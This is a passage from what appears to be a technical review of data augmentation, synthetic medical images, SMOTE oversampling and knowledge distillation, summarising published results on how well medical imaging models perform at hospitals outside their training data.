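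Whether an altered image still matches its label depends on the diagnosis. The heart normally points to the left, but in people with dextrocardia it points to the right. A mirrored normal chest X-ray therefore looks much like one showing dextrocardia, and a model meant to detect the condition would be trained on such images labelled as normal. For pneumothorax, mirroring does little harm because either lung can collapse. Heavy blurring is riskier because it can erase the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung while the image is still labelled as pneumothorax.

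### Altered copies are not new patients

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training images, such as a tilted or brighter version of an image of a patient's collapsed lung. These copies cannot show a smaller collapse, or a collapse in a child, if no patient in the training data had one.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, put a related limit into mathematical form. They analysed a linear regression trained on data from *D* hospitals that differ in *p* features. Some of these features help with diagnosis everywhere, such as signs of how advanced a hospital's cancers are. Others, such as dye colour, do not, but when there are few hospitals they can match the diagnosis by chance. If *D* is smaller than *p*, the model's expected extra error at new hospitals, compared with the best possible model, is at least

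*E*(1 − *D*/*p*),

where *E* is the extra error of a model that ignores everything that varies between hospitals. With three hospitals and 100 such features, the model loses at least 97% of *E*, even with unlimited patients from each hospital.

Generic augmentation, such as mirroring, does not change this limit because it varies features that have the same distribution at every hospital. Targeted augmentation randomises only the misleading differences between hospitals, such as dye colour, so the model can no longer use them. Once there are enough training hospitals to learn the useful features, the extra error falls roughly in proportion to log(*D*)/*D*, where *D* is the number of training hospitals. In simulations with only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation also reduced errors at new hospitals, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. Generic augmentation therefore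 mainly helps with small datasets, while a non-representative dataset needs changes that imitate the missing hospitals.

### Stain colour in pathology

The clearest early success came from pathology, where slides from different laboratories differ mainly in color. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, trained networks only on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They tested the networks on nine other sets of slides, eight from elsewhere and one that Radboud had stained and scanned differently. The four tasks included finding cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, for which the training images came from four slides.

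The table shows the AUC for the lymph-node task at four outside laboratories and the average over all nine test sets. Each column includes the changes from the columns to its left and adds more.

| Test slides | Rotation and mirroring | Plus shape, noise, blur, brightness and contrast | Plus stain colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canisius-Wilhelmina, Nijmegen | 0.811 | 0.899 | 0.952 |
| Eastern Netherlands laboratory | 0.563 | 0.634 | 0.976 |
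| Rijnstate, Arnhem | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.946 |
| University Medical Center Utrecht | 0.406 | 0.177 | 0.968 |
| Average of all nine sets | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

An AUC of 0.177 means that the network usually ranked healthy tissue from Utrecht above tumour. Varying the stain colour corrected this without any images from Utrecht, and performance on Radboud's own test slides fell by less than 1% on average. Converting the slides to greyscale, while still varying brightness and contrast, gave an average AUC of 0.94. Most of the gain therefore came from stopping the network from relying on colour, although colour carried a little useful information.

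*Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) used a generative network that learns the colours of several laboratories and recolours each slide in the style of other hospitals, instead of varying colours at random. On outside hospitals, this method performed better than ordinary colour changes. Its score for detecting tumour also varied less between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary colour changes and 0.22 for geometric changes alone.

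### Stacked changes for outlining organs

Images from different scanners can differ in subtle ways. In *When Unseen Domain Generalization is Unnecessary?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore trained networks on scans altered in up to nine ways. The networks learned to outline the prostate and part of the heart on MRI, and another part of the heart on ultrasound, from 8 to 26 training scans per task. The nine changes were applied in sequence, each with a probability of one half. With random cropping alone, the average Dice score was 89.1 on scans from the same source and 49.8 on outside datasets. With all nine changes, the scores rose to 91.6 and 80.0.

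The most useful augmentation differed between datasets. On one external prostate dataset, sharpening alone raised the score from 58.0 to 82.8, while rotation had no effect. On ultrasound images from another manufacturer, changing the image scale raised the score from 51.7 to 84.1. On one heart dataset, no single augmentation raised the score above 13, but all nine together raised it to 65.5. Combining augmentations can cover several possibilities when the most useful one is not known in advance.

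For the prostate, Zhang and colleagues also trained on 465 scans from centres around the world. The comparison below averages their scores on the three datasets that were external in both experiments.

| Training scans | Cropping only | All nine changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 from one public dataset | 65.1 | 84.0 |
| 465 from many centres | 87.4 | 89.8 |

Augmentation closed most of the performance gap between training on 26 scans and training on 465, a considerable success for a method that needs no new patients. But training on the 465 scans without augmentation still gave better results than training on the 26 with it, and augmenting the larger set added only 2.4 points.

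The same recipe can also worsen performance. *Domain Generalization for Medical Imaging Classification with Linear-Dependency Regularization* (2020) tested a version called BigAug on outlining the grey matter of the spinal cord. With the default settings, the network did worse on unseen sites than one trained without BigAug. It did somewhat better than that baseline after the researchers searched a wide range of settings and reported the best result, but such a search requires labelled scans. The grey matter is small and faint, so image changes that are harmless for a prostate may well hide it.

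### The Camelyon17 hospital benchmark

Camelyon17 has become the standard test for these methods. It contains lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, cut into small patches, and the model must decide whether each patch contains tumour. In the version most researchers use, three hospitals supply about 302,000 training patches, a fourth supplies patches for choosing between models, and the fifth supplies 85,000 test patches, half with tumour. There are far fewer patients than patches, and patches from the same slide are closely related.

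Gao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 from random parameters and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

| Augmentation | Accuracy at training hospitals (%) | Accuracy at the new hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| CutMix | 84.7 | 60.9 |
| MixUp | 86.9 | 69.4 |
| RandAugment (random generic changes) | 94.9 | 75.3 |
| Stain colour | 96.7 | 90.5 |

Varying the stain colour reduced the error rate at the new hospital from 35% to under 10%. RandAugment was almost as good at the training hospitals but 15 points worse at the new one, so a team that tested only at the training hospitals would hardly have noticed the difference. CutMix did worse than no augmentation, perhaps because it combined the shapes of cells from different patients. The section on statistics explained the weakness of training a network to produce features that do not reveal the hospital. Here that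 approach reached 64.5% accuracy, no better than using no augmentation.

Colour augmentation matters less when the network is pretrained. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions from the web, accuracy at the new hospital was 96.0% without colour augmentation and 97.1% with it. The 25-point gain from stain augmentation is therefore specific to a network trained from scratch.

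A 2025 method avoids guessing by looking at the new hospital's images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, split each image into waves of different frequencies. Every wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. Phase carries most of the information about shapes, and amplitude carries much of the overall style. For a training image *x*₁ and an image *x*₂ from the new hospital, the software blends the amplitudes,

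*A* = (1 − *λ*)*A*(*x*₁) + *λA*(*x*₂),

and rebuilds the image with the phase of *x*₁. The cells stay where they were but take on some of the new hospital's style.

A network already pretrained on unlabelled slides reached 91.4% accuracy at the new hospital without this step and 95.3% with it. Blending the pixels directly lowered accuracy to 69.8%, because it overlays one patient's cells on another's. Using both, with tuned proportions, gave 96.3%. The method needs unlabelled slides from the new hospital, which a company selling a finished model to hundreds of hospitals will not have.

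Data augmentation produces large gains on Camelyon17 because its hospitals differ in a way that researchers already understood and could imitate with a formula. Hospitals may also treat different diseases or label scans by different rules, and changing the pixels cannot imitate those differences.

### How a generator makes an image

Generative models learn possible variations from data instead of using a list written by developers. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one of the two competing networks turns random numbers, and often a label such as "pneumothorax", into an image. A GAN can end up producing only a few kinds of convincing image, because its training does not directly reward it for covering every kind of patient.

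A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes a real scan *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise *ε*:

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ε*.

The number *a*ₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step *t* increases, so the scan gradually disappears. The network receives the noisy image, the step and usually a label or text description, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps. Diffusion models usually produce more varied images than GANs, but they are slower.

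### What a generator can add

Suppose the pneumothorax team trains a generator from scratch on the scans of its 210 training patients. The software computes every synthetic X-ray from those scans and some random numbers. Random numbers contain no information about collapsed lungs, so the synthetic images can't add any information about the disease to what the scans already contain, and a perfect learning method would gain nothing from the synthetic images.

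Synthetic images can still help because real training methods are not perfect. Like ordinary augmentation, they can make it harder for a network to memorise individual scans. They can also give more weight to an under-represented group, with the same limit as the reweighting described earlier. If the hospital has unlabelled scans, the generator can learn from those too.

A generator pretrained on data from elsewhere passes some information about other patients to the classifier through its synthetic images. This is an indirect way of sharing data, and its value depends on who those patients were and how faithfully the generator reproduces them. A comparison of models trained with and without synthetic images must therefore count the patients whose data were used to train the generator.

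### The strongest results for synthetic images

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used diffusion models to create synthetic tissue slides, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They generated equal numbers of images for each group, such as each sex or hospital, while keeping the original disease rates. They then trained classifiers on the real and synthetic images together.

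On Camelyon17, the generator learned from the labelled patches and 1.8 million unlabelled ones from the same three training hospitals. Synthetic images with colour augmentation raised accuracy at the new hospital by 48.5% relative to a model with no augmentation, but by only 3.2% relative to a model with colour augmentation. This implies that colour augmentation alone improved accuracy by about 44%. The synthetic images helped more when two of the hospitals supplied only 100 labelled patches each. They then matched the results of other methods that used 100 times as many labels, although the test patches came from the training hospitals.

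The chest X-ray result is stronger evidence of better performance at other hospitals, because the generator was trained on about 201,000 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection and none from the outside hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On the NIH X-rays, the average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% relative to the baseline, a larger gain than on Stanford's own patients. The gap in AUC between men and women shrank by 45%.

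In an experiment on skin conditions, Ktena and colleagues limited one sex to at most 100 labelled training images. Adding synthetic images conditioned on diagnosis and sex raised sensitivity for three skin cancers by 27% on patients from the American source and by 64% on those from the Australian source. These are the study's most impressive figures, but the generator had also been trained on unlabelled images from the Australian source. A hospital could do the same if the clinic where it plans to use the model supplied unlabelled photographs, though the experiment does not show what would happen if the clinic supplied none.

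These generators were also trained on far more images than most hospitals have. The study is convincing evidence that a generator can make better use of large collections, including unlabelled ones, but it does not test one trained from scratch on 210 people. Ktena and colleagues warn against using generated images instead of collecting more data.

### Later tests at other hospitals

Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, compared several ways of using synthetic images. They further trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator pretrained on web images, on 68,000 chest X-rays and their reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one Boston hospital. The resulting model, RoentGen-v2, generates X-rays from a description of the findings and the patient's age, sex and race. They used it to make 565,000 synthetic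 X-rays with a more even mix of patients, then trained classifiers in four ways. The table gives the AUC averaged over diseases.

| Test set | Real only | Synthetic only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (same source) | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| National Institutes of Health | 0.661 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
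| Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.635 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing gave no benefit in Boston but helped at three of the four outside sites, so testing only in Boston would not have shown its value. Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards gave the highest score at every site, probably because the final stage, which used only real X-rays, corrected some of the generator's errors.

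After synthetic pretraining, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match one trained on all 66,000. A hospital with only 10,000 X-rays might not achieve the same on its own, because the generator was trained on 68,000. The classifier trained only on real X-rays also started from ImageNet weights. Krones showed that extra pretraining on real chest X-rays improves on that starting point too, so part of the advantage may come from pretraining on chest X-rays of any kind.

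Haberl, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, tested conditions much closer to those of a small hospital. Their dataset had 181 bone scans from Brescia, Italy, only 11 of which showed signs of cancer that had spread to the bones. A classifier trained on these scans had an AUC of 0.44 in internal tests and between 0.49 and 0.63 on four other sets of patients, little or no better than guessing. They then added synthetic scans from a GAN trained on 9,170 patients in Vienna. With 50 synthetic scans for every real one, the AUC rose by an average of 33 points across the internal and external tests.

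The local dataset had 68 scans with signs of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart. The original AUC was already between 0.90 and 0.98, and synthetic scans added about 5 points. Synthetic scans helped most where the local data were of little use on their own.

Classifiers trained on synthetic scans alone did about as well as those trained on the mixture of real and synthetic scans, so the improvement came mainly from the Vienna patients' data rather than from any new use of data from the 181 local patients. One of the four outside test sets also came from Vienna, in later years, but the others came from Florence, Lisbon and China. Sharing a classifier trained on Vienna's real scans instead would be simpler for a hospital that wants only these two diagnoses.

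General-purpose image generators can now supply training images without any medical dataset. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used Nano Banana, a commercial image generator, to generate X-rays, CT images and photographs of the retina. They trained classifiers only on these images and tested them on images from real patients. The comparison models in the table used real images, including VisionFM, a foundation model for eye images, which was fine-tuned on real photographs for the retinal detachment comparison.

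| Task and real test set | AUC, synthetic training | AUC, real training |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray dataset | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA dataset | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones on CT | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public dataset | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private cohort | 0.663 | 0.628 |

None of the differences on the public datasets was statistically significant, though real images did better in all three comparisons on X-rays and CT. A commercial generator with no special medical training came remarkably close. Nano Banana may have trained on public medical datasets, as Peng and colleagues point out, but it cannot have trained on the private one. This could explain the fall to 0.663 on the private cohort, but VisionFM fell just as far, so the private photographs may be harder to classify.

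The unedited X-rays had watermarks and showed too much of the body. Training on them instead of cropped versions lowered the AUC on the Chest X-Ray dataset from 0.792 to 0.643. Calibration was also inconsistent. Models trained on synthetic images estimated risk better than those trained on real images for pneumonia and kidney stones, but they tended to overestimate risk on other tasks.

### How many synthetic images to use

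There is no generally correct share of synthetic images. Moroianu and colleagues started with 66,000 real X-rays and found that the gain from mixing levelled off at about five synthetic X-rays per real one. Haberl and colleagues started with only 181 real images and saw gains up to ratios of 50 or 100 synthetic images per real one. The best ratio depends on how much the generator can add beyond the local data. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, a systematic review, found that only 110 of 160 studies reported the ratio, and that equal numbers of real and synthetic images were common.

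Replacing real images with synthetic ones is riskier than adding synthetic images to a real dataset. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) trained classifiers to grade early embryos. Adding synthetic images improved accuracy, but once they replaced more than 60% of the real ones, accuracy fell significantly with every generator tested. In Peng and colleagues' study of ultrasound images of the neck arteries, however, replacing 240 real images from the youngest and oldest groups did not lower the AUC for predicting age group, which was 0.729, compared with 0.719 for real images only.

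How well synthetic images work can also differ between datasets for the same diagnosis. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) trained classifiers to detect blood clots in the lungs. On one public dataset, classifiers trained on synthetic images performed almost as well as those trained on real ones. On the other, they were clearly worse, and classifiers trained on a mix of real and synthetic images fell in between. A team can find the best share of synthetic images only by comparing several on real patients, which again favours hospitals with enough patients for a reliable test.

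### Copied patients and lost findings

Generative models sometimes reproduce images of the patients they were trained on. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) cites a study in which diffusion models reproduced 59% of a small set of blood-vessel scans and 33% of a larger set of knee MRI scans. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes a later comparison by the same research group, across several kinds of scan, in which more than 37% of patients appeared in the synthetic images and nearly 70% of the generated samples were copies of a patient's scan. Research on brain MRI and chest X-rays, cited by *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), found that small datasets make copying worse and that diffusion models copied more than a GAN did.

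Text descriptions can also lead a model to copy its training images. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) linked copied images from MIMIC-CXR, the dataset used to train RoentGen-v2, to the marks that replace identifying details in the dataset's reports.

Copying is mainly a privacy problem, but it also affects reliability. If 70% of the synthetic scans are copies, a dataset that appears to add thousands of new patients mostly repeats the old ones. Haberl and colleagues searched their synthetic bone scans for copies and found no exact ones, perhaps because their GAN was trained on scans from 9,170 patients. Their four physicians could not tell real scans from synthetic ones, but this does not rule out copying, because copies of real scans would also look real.

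Synthetic data can also leave out unusual patients. Haberl and colleagues warn that synthetic scans may not include drains, tubes or catheters. They also discarded any synthetic scan whose label did not match a separate classifier's prediction. This removes mistakes, but it probably removes atypical disease as well, because classifiers are most often wrong about atypical cases.

Moroianu and colleagues used a similar filter for age, sex and race. They generated about 156,000 X-rays for each of four racial or ethnic groups and discarded 58,558 in total. Their counts imply that about 58,000 of the discarded images were meant to show Asian patients. This group therefore received the fewest synthetic images, even though it was also the smallest in the generator's training data, with 2,452 X-rays. Almost every image passed for Hispanic patients, who had 5,521 X-rays in the training data. A shortage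 of real X-rays therefore can't fully explain the rejections, and the classifier that checked race may be partly at fault.

### Oversampling clinical records

In clinical records, the usual shortage is of patients with the outcome. If 50 of 1,000 patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 95% of the time. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) adds artificial patients to the smaller group. It picks a real patient *a* who died, finds another patient *b* who also died and had similar measurements, and creates

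new patient = *a* + *u*(*b* − *a*),

where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the two were aged 60 and 70 and *u* is 0.5, the new patient is 65, with every other measurement also halfway between. All the new patients lie between existing ones, so SMOTE cannot create a kind of death that the data do not contain.

Adding 900 artificial deaths would make the groups equal in size, but it also changes the death rate the model learns. The odds of death in the training data rise from 1:19 to 1:1. If the artificial patients resemble the real ones, the model will multiply every patient's odds by about 19. A true risk of 1% becomes 16% and a true risk of 10% becomes 68%, while the AUC stays the same.

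In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to simulated patients and to real data on ovarian tumours. They compared SMOTE with duplicating patients from the smaller group, discarding patients from the larger one, and doing nothing. All three corrections made the models strongly overestimate risk, and none increased the AUC. The corrections raised sensitivity at the usual threshold of 50%, but lowering the threshold of the uncorrected model had a similar effect without distorting the risk estimates.

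Carriero and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to more flexible machine-learning models. Models without a correction were always at least as well calibrated as those with one, and later recalibration could not always restore good calibration. SMOTE may still be acceptable for a system that only ranks patients, but a doctor should not read its scores as risks.

*Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* presents HealthGen, a generative model trained on intensive-care records. It produces synthetic patients' measurements over time, including the gaps where nobody ordered a test. The researchers used it to add patients from under-represented groups and found that this made predictions fairer in some settings. The records all came from MIMIC-III, a collection from a single hospital, so the experiment tests the effect of better balance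 among patient groups but not performance at a new hospital. A generator that reproduces missing tests will also reproduce any tendency to test one group less often.

### Copies in both the training and test sets

Augmentation can also make a model appear far more reliable than it is if the team augments the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Suppose the pneumothorax team makes nine altered copies of each of its 300 scans and then assigns 20% of the 3,000 images at random to the test set. The probability that a test image has no other version of the same scan in the training set would be 0.2⁹, which is less than one in a million. A network could therefore score well by recognising patients it has already seen, and memorising more of the training images would raise its score.

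SMOTE causes the same problem if the team applies it before splitting the data, because an artificial training patient may be interpolated from two people in the test set. Training a generator on all 300 patients and then testing the classifier on 60 of them also causes it. If the generator copies a third of its patients, about 20 of the 60 could appear in the training data as supposedly synthetic patients.

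Splitting the data by patient before doing anything else helps keep images of the same person out of both the training and test sets. In *Improving the Generalizability and Performance of an Ultrasound Deep Learning Model*, Wu, Smith and colleagues (2024) worked with 641 lung ultrasound clips from 238 patients at three hospitals. To make up for a shortage of abnormal examples, they took up to ten images from a single clip. They kept all of a patient's clips on the same side of each split and augmented only the training data. An image generator should likewise learn only from the training patients. Even then, repeated scans of one person filed under different identifiers can end up on both sides of a split. The best protection against this is to test on patients from a hospital that supplied no data to either the classifier or the generator.

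## Experiments on distillation into smaller models

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model that has usually trained on far more data than one hospital has. These answers give the hospital information about other patients, as do the images from a generator trained elsewhere.

Models are usually distilled to make them faster. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, adapted four pathology foundation models to recognise dividing cells. The models processed 80 to 342 cells per second on a workstation's graphics card, while the much smaller ResNet-18 was 68 to 287 times faster. Speed matters because one slide can contain thousands of candidate cells. A small student model can also run on a clinic's own computers, so the scans need not leave the building.

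For a hospital with few labels, the teacher's estimates may be more useful than a smaller model's speed. If the pneumothorax team has 5,000 unlabelled X-rays, a teacher can estimate the diagnosis for all of them. *Explainable Neutrosophic Knowledge Distillation Model for Ocular Disease Classification* describes an earlier study that used unlabelled retinal photographs this way and improved accuracy by an average of 6%. A student can also need fewer inputs than its teacher. In *Dynamic multimodal survival prediction in multiple myeloma*, the teacher used repeated laboratory tests and treatment history, but the student needed only gene expression and five baseline measurements, which were also available for an outside cohort. Developers also hope that a student will overfit less, because it has fewer parameters.

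### Learning from softened outputs

A network produces a score for each possible diagnosis. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each one by a temperature *T*, raises *e* to the result, and divides each of these powers by their sum. Suppose a teacher gives an X-ray a score of 4 for pneumothorax, 1 for emphysema and 0 for a normal lung. At a temperature of 1, the rounded probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%. At a temperature of 4, they are 54%, 26% and 20%. The higher temperature keeps the diagnoses in the same order but gives the less likely ones a larger share of the probability.

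The standard loss, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularised in 2015, is a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − *w*) · CE(*y*, *p*) + *w* · *T*² · KL(*q*′ ‖ *p*′).

Here *y* is the true label, *p* is the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, and *q*′ and *p*′ are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities. CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives the correct diagnosis. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of *q*′ ln(*q*′/*p*′) over all diagnoses, and is zero when *q*′ and *p*′ are identical. The factor *T*² keeps the second term from shrinking as the temperature rises. For unlabelled images, only the second term applies.

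The true label records only that the patient has a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The teacher's outputs also show that this X-ray looks more like emphysema than like a normal lung. If a student gives pneumothorax the same 94% but swaps the other two probabilities, its error on the true label does not change, but the second term adds a penalty of 0.03 at a temperature of 1 and 0.23 at a temperature of 4. Softening the outputs therefore pushes the student to learn the finer distinctions. With only two possible diagnoses, one probability determines the other, so the student learns only how confident the teacher is.

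Some methods also train the student to match the teacher's internal features, which requires no diagnoses at all.

### How a fault can pass from teacher to student

If the teacher has learned to detect chest drains instead of collapsed lungs, a student that copies it well will do the same. Training the student on the true labels as well can correct this only if the labelled scans include enough untreated patients, who have a collapsed lung but no drain.

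A reliable teacher can also produce an unreliable student. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher only on the images used for training, called transfer images. If these all come from one hospital, the loss doesn't measure how much the two models' outputs differ on scans from elsewhere.

A student can learn a shortcut that its teacher does not have. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* trained a teacher on about 580 clean chest X-rays and a student on X-rays in which a small planted square always coincided with pneumothorax. Without distillation, the student's sensitivity differed by 100 percentage points between patients with and without the square. The gap was 66 points when the student copied only the teacher's final outputs. Because the square always appeared with the disease in training, a student could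 reproduce most of the teacher's answers by detecting the square.

Training the student to also match the teacher at five of the inner layers reduced the gap to 8 points, close to the 2 points of a model trained on clean images. On X-rays from another hospital, this student had an AUC of 0.759, compared with 0.548 without distillation and 0.737 for the model trained on clean images. Distillation succeeded here, but it requires a set of images known to be free of the shortcut, and the square was artificial.

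The teacher had not learned a shortcut, so the experiment does not show that a student can inherit one from its teacher. That conclusion follows from the loss, but it is a theoretical argument, not an experimental result. Some medical evidence on the effect of using a narrow set of transfer images comes from tests on other scanners and other patients.

### A student steadier than its teacher

The strongest case for distillation is H0-mini, a pathology model with 86 million parameters. Filiot, Dop and colleagues (2025) distilled it from H-optimus-0, which has 1.1 billion parameters, using 43 million patches from 6,093 public slides, in *Distilling foundation models for robust and efficient models in digital pathology*. H0-mini runs ten times as fast as its teacher and averaged 0.782 on a set of standard pathology tasks, compared with the teacher's 0.789.

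The researchers tested robustness on PLISM, the matched slides that SPECTRA also used. They measured how often a patch's match from another version of the slide was among the ten patches most similar to it. When only the scanner changed, the median was 86% for H0-mini and 74% for its teacher. When only the stain changed, the medians were 32% and 33%, so H0-mini improved on its teacher only across scanners. This improvement may come from the training method. The software altered each patch in two ways and gave one version to the teacher and the other to H0-mini, which had to produce a summary that matched the teacher's.

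H0-mini also did well on outside patients. Filiot, Dop and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,109 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas to predict whether a breast cancer had oestrogen receptors, then tested them on two French cohorts and one American one. The AUCs were 0.95, 0.76 and 0.88 with H0-mini and almost identical with its teacher. But when a laboratory had stained or scanned the same tumour in different ways, H0-mini's predictions were more consistent than its teacher's in two of the three cohorts. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, H0-mini scored 0.82 against its teacher's 0.72 in one cohort and 0.98 against 0.90 in another, and both scored 0.97 in the third.

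The researchers own stock in Owkin and Bioptimus, the two companies behind this work. In the later fine-tuning study by Filiot and colleagues, H0-mini and its teacher had almost the same Robustness Index (0.814 and 0.811), so the student kept its teacher's robustness across hospitals but did not clearly improve on it.

A larger teacher does not always give a better student. In *DistillPath*, Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026) distilled four pathology models into the same 22-million-parameter network, which other researchers had already pretrained on tissue. All four students improved on the original network, including on PLISM. On one set of tasks, the original network averaged 0.764. The student of H-optimus-0, the largest teacher, averaged 0.769, the lowest of the four, while Virchow2's student averaged 0.795. However, more than half of Virchow2's gain came from a single breast-tissue task,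 and the researchers ran each distillation only once. Each run took little more than a day on one consumer graphics card, so a hospital team could run the method itself.

### Students on an unfamiliar scanner

There is little evidence on how distilled models perform outside their training data. A useful test would compare the teacher, the distilled student and an undistilled student of the same size on the same outside images. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez did this with 4,435 cells from 150 breast cancers, divided equally among three scanners. They trained on two scanners and tested on the third, holding out each scanner in turn. Unlike most tests of H0-mini, theirs measured F1 at a fixed threshold, as a laboratory would use. The table gives the results with H-optimus-0 as the teacher.

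| Model | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on expert labels, no teacher | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Distilled student | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Distilled student, scores shifted to match the teacher | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Student distilled again with unlabelled images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Teacher | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Distillation did not significantly improve ResNet-18's F1 with any of the four teachers, though its AUC rose from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894. The distilled model ranked cells better, but its scores shifted on the new scanner and the old threshold no longer fit, a problem that checking only the AUC would have missed. On one scanner, it labelled 21% of the cells as dividing, when the true share was 35%.

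For the repair in the third row, the researchers ran the teacher on some unlabelled images from the new scanner and added one constant to all the student's scores so that they agreed with the teacher's as closely as possible. With five images, this worked nearly as well as a threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels. With a different teacher, UNI, the shift raised ResNet-18's F1 by only 0.004, because UNI's own threshold was poor. In this case, a fault in the teacher did pass to the student in medical data, though the fault was a badly placed threshold rather than a shortcut.

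Distilling again with unlabelled images from the new scanner helped most. ResNet-18 still reached 0.769 when ordinary ResNet-18 students, rather than a foundation model, supplied the answers for those images. Much of the student's earlier shortfall therefore came from a lack of images from the new scanner, which supports the argument about narrow transfer images. The study covers one organ and three scanners, and its cells came from a list experts had already drawn up.

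### Students on outside patients

In *OrthKD*, Xu, Chen and Cao (2026) tested distillation for grading diabetic eye disease, training on 132,049 retinal photographs from California and India. The teacher had 12 million parameters and the student had 5.4 million. The table shows agreement with expert graders, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | California (same source) | Messidor-2 (Europe) | IDRiD (India) |
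|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.876 | 0.785 | 0.749 |
| Student, no distillation | 0.853 | 0.507 | 0.516 |
| Student, standard distillation | 0.878 | 0.587 | 0.701 |
| Student, OrthKD | 0.885 | 0.728 | 0.743 |

On photographs from California, the distilled student performed as well as its teacher. It recovered less than a third of the teacher's advantage over the undistilled student on European photographs, and about four fifths on Indian ones. The distilled student may have matched its teacher better on the Indian photographs because some of the training images came from India. It may also be too small to hold everything the teacher learned.

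OrthKD adds a second, weaker teacher, from which the student copies only internal features. An extra penalty discourages overlap between what the student learns from the two teachers. In a simpler version of the method, the student also copied the weak teacher's diagnoses. This did some harm, as agreement in California fell to 0.869, but the same student scored 0.659 on Messidor-2, better than with the strong teacher alone. The exact gains are uncertain because Xu and colleagues trained each model only once, and in Krones's experiments scores on outside data varied much more between runs than scores on internal data.

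In *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the teacher model used CT scans and the student model used X-rays of the same 510 patients to detect COVID-19. The student was no smaller than the ordinary X-ray model, so the experiment tests information transfer rather than compression. Distillation raised the average of sensitivity and specificity by 3.7 points on held-out patients. On 126 X-rays from another source, all the models, distilled or not, performed close to chance, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. The COVID-19 patients and the others came from separate data releases with different mixes of X-ray detectors, so the models could plausibly have relied on differences between the releases instead of signs of disease, but Ma and colleagues could not establish the cause of the poor results.

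Their teacher had already trained on the patients it labelled for the student. It labelled roughly 95% of them correctly, so its answers mostly repeated the original labels. Small hospitals could have the same problem. A teacher fine-tuned on the pneumothorax team's 210 patients would probably add little if the student then trained on the same 210.

*NeuroPlast*, another distillation study, reports that its models performed much worse on images from outside sources. A pneumonia model trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou was 97.9% accurate there and 79.5% accurate on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. On those outside images, it still detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged about 40% of normal X-rays. A skin model detected 45.2% of melanomas in images from Vienna but only 18.6% in images from Barcelona. Models trained without a teacher can decline as much, so these figures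 do not show that distillation caused the declines.

*Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records* reports a more favourable result for clinical notes. Using data from Dana-Farber and Memorial Sloan Kettering, two American cancer centres, the study found that distillation could transfer models between centres without anyone publishing a model trained on identifiable records. It tested only the extraction of cancer outcomes from notes, such as whether a tumour has grown.

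### Losses that fall unevenly on patients

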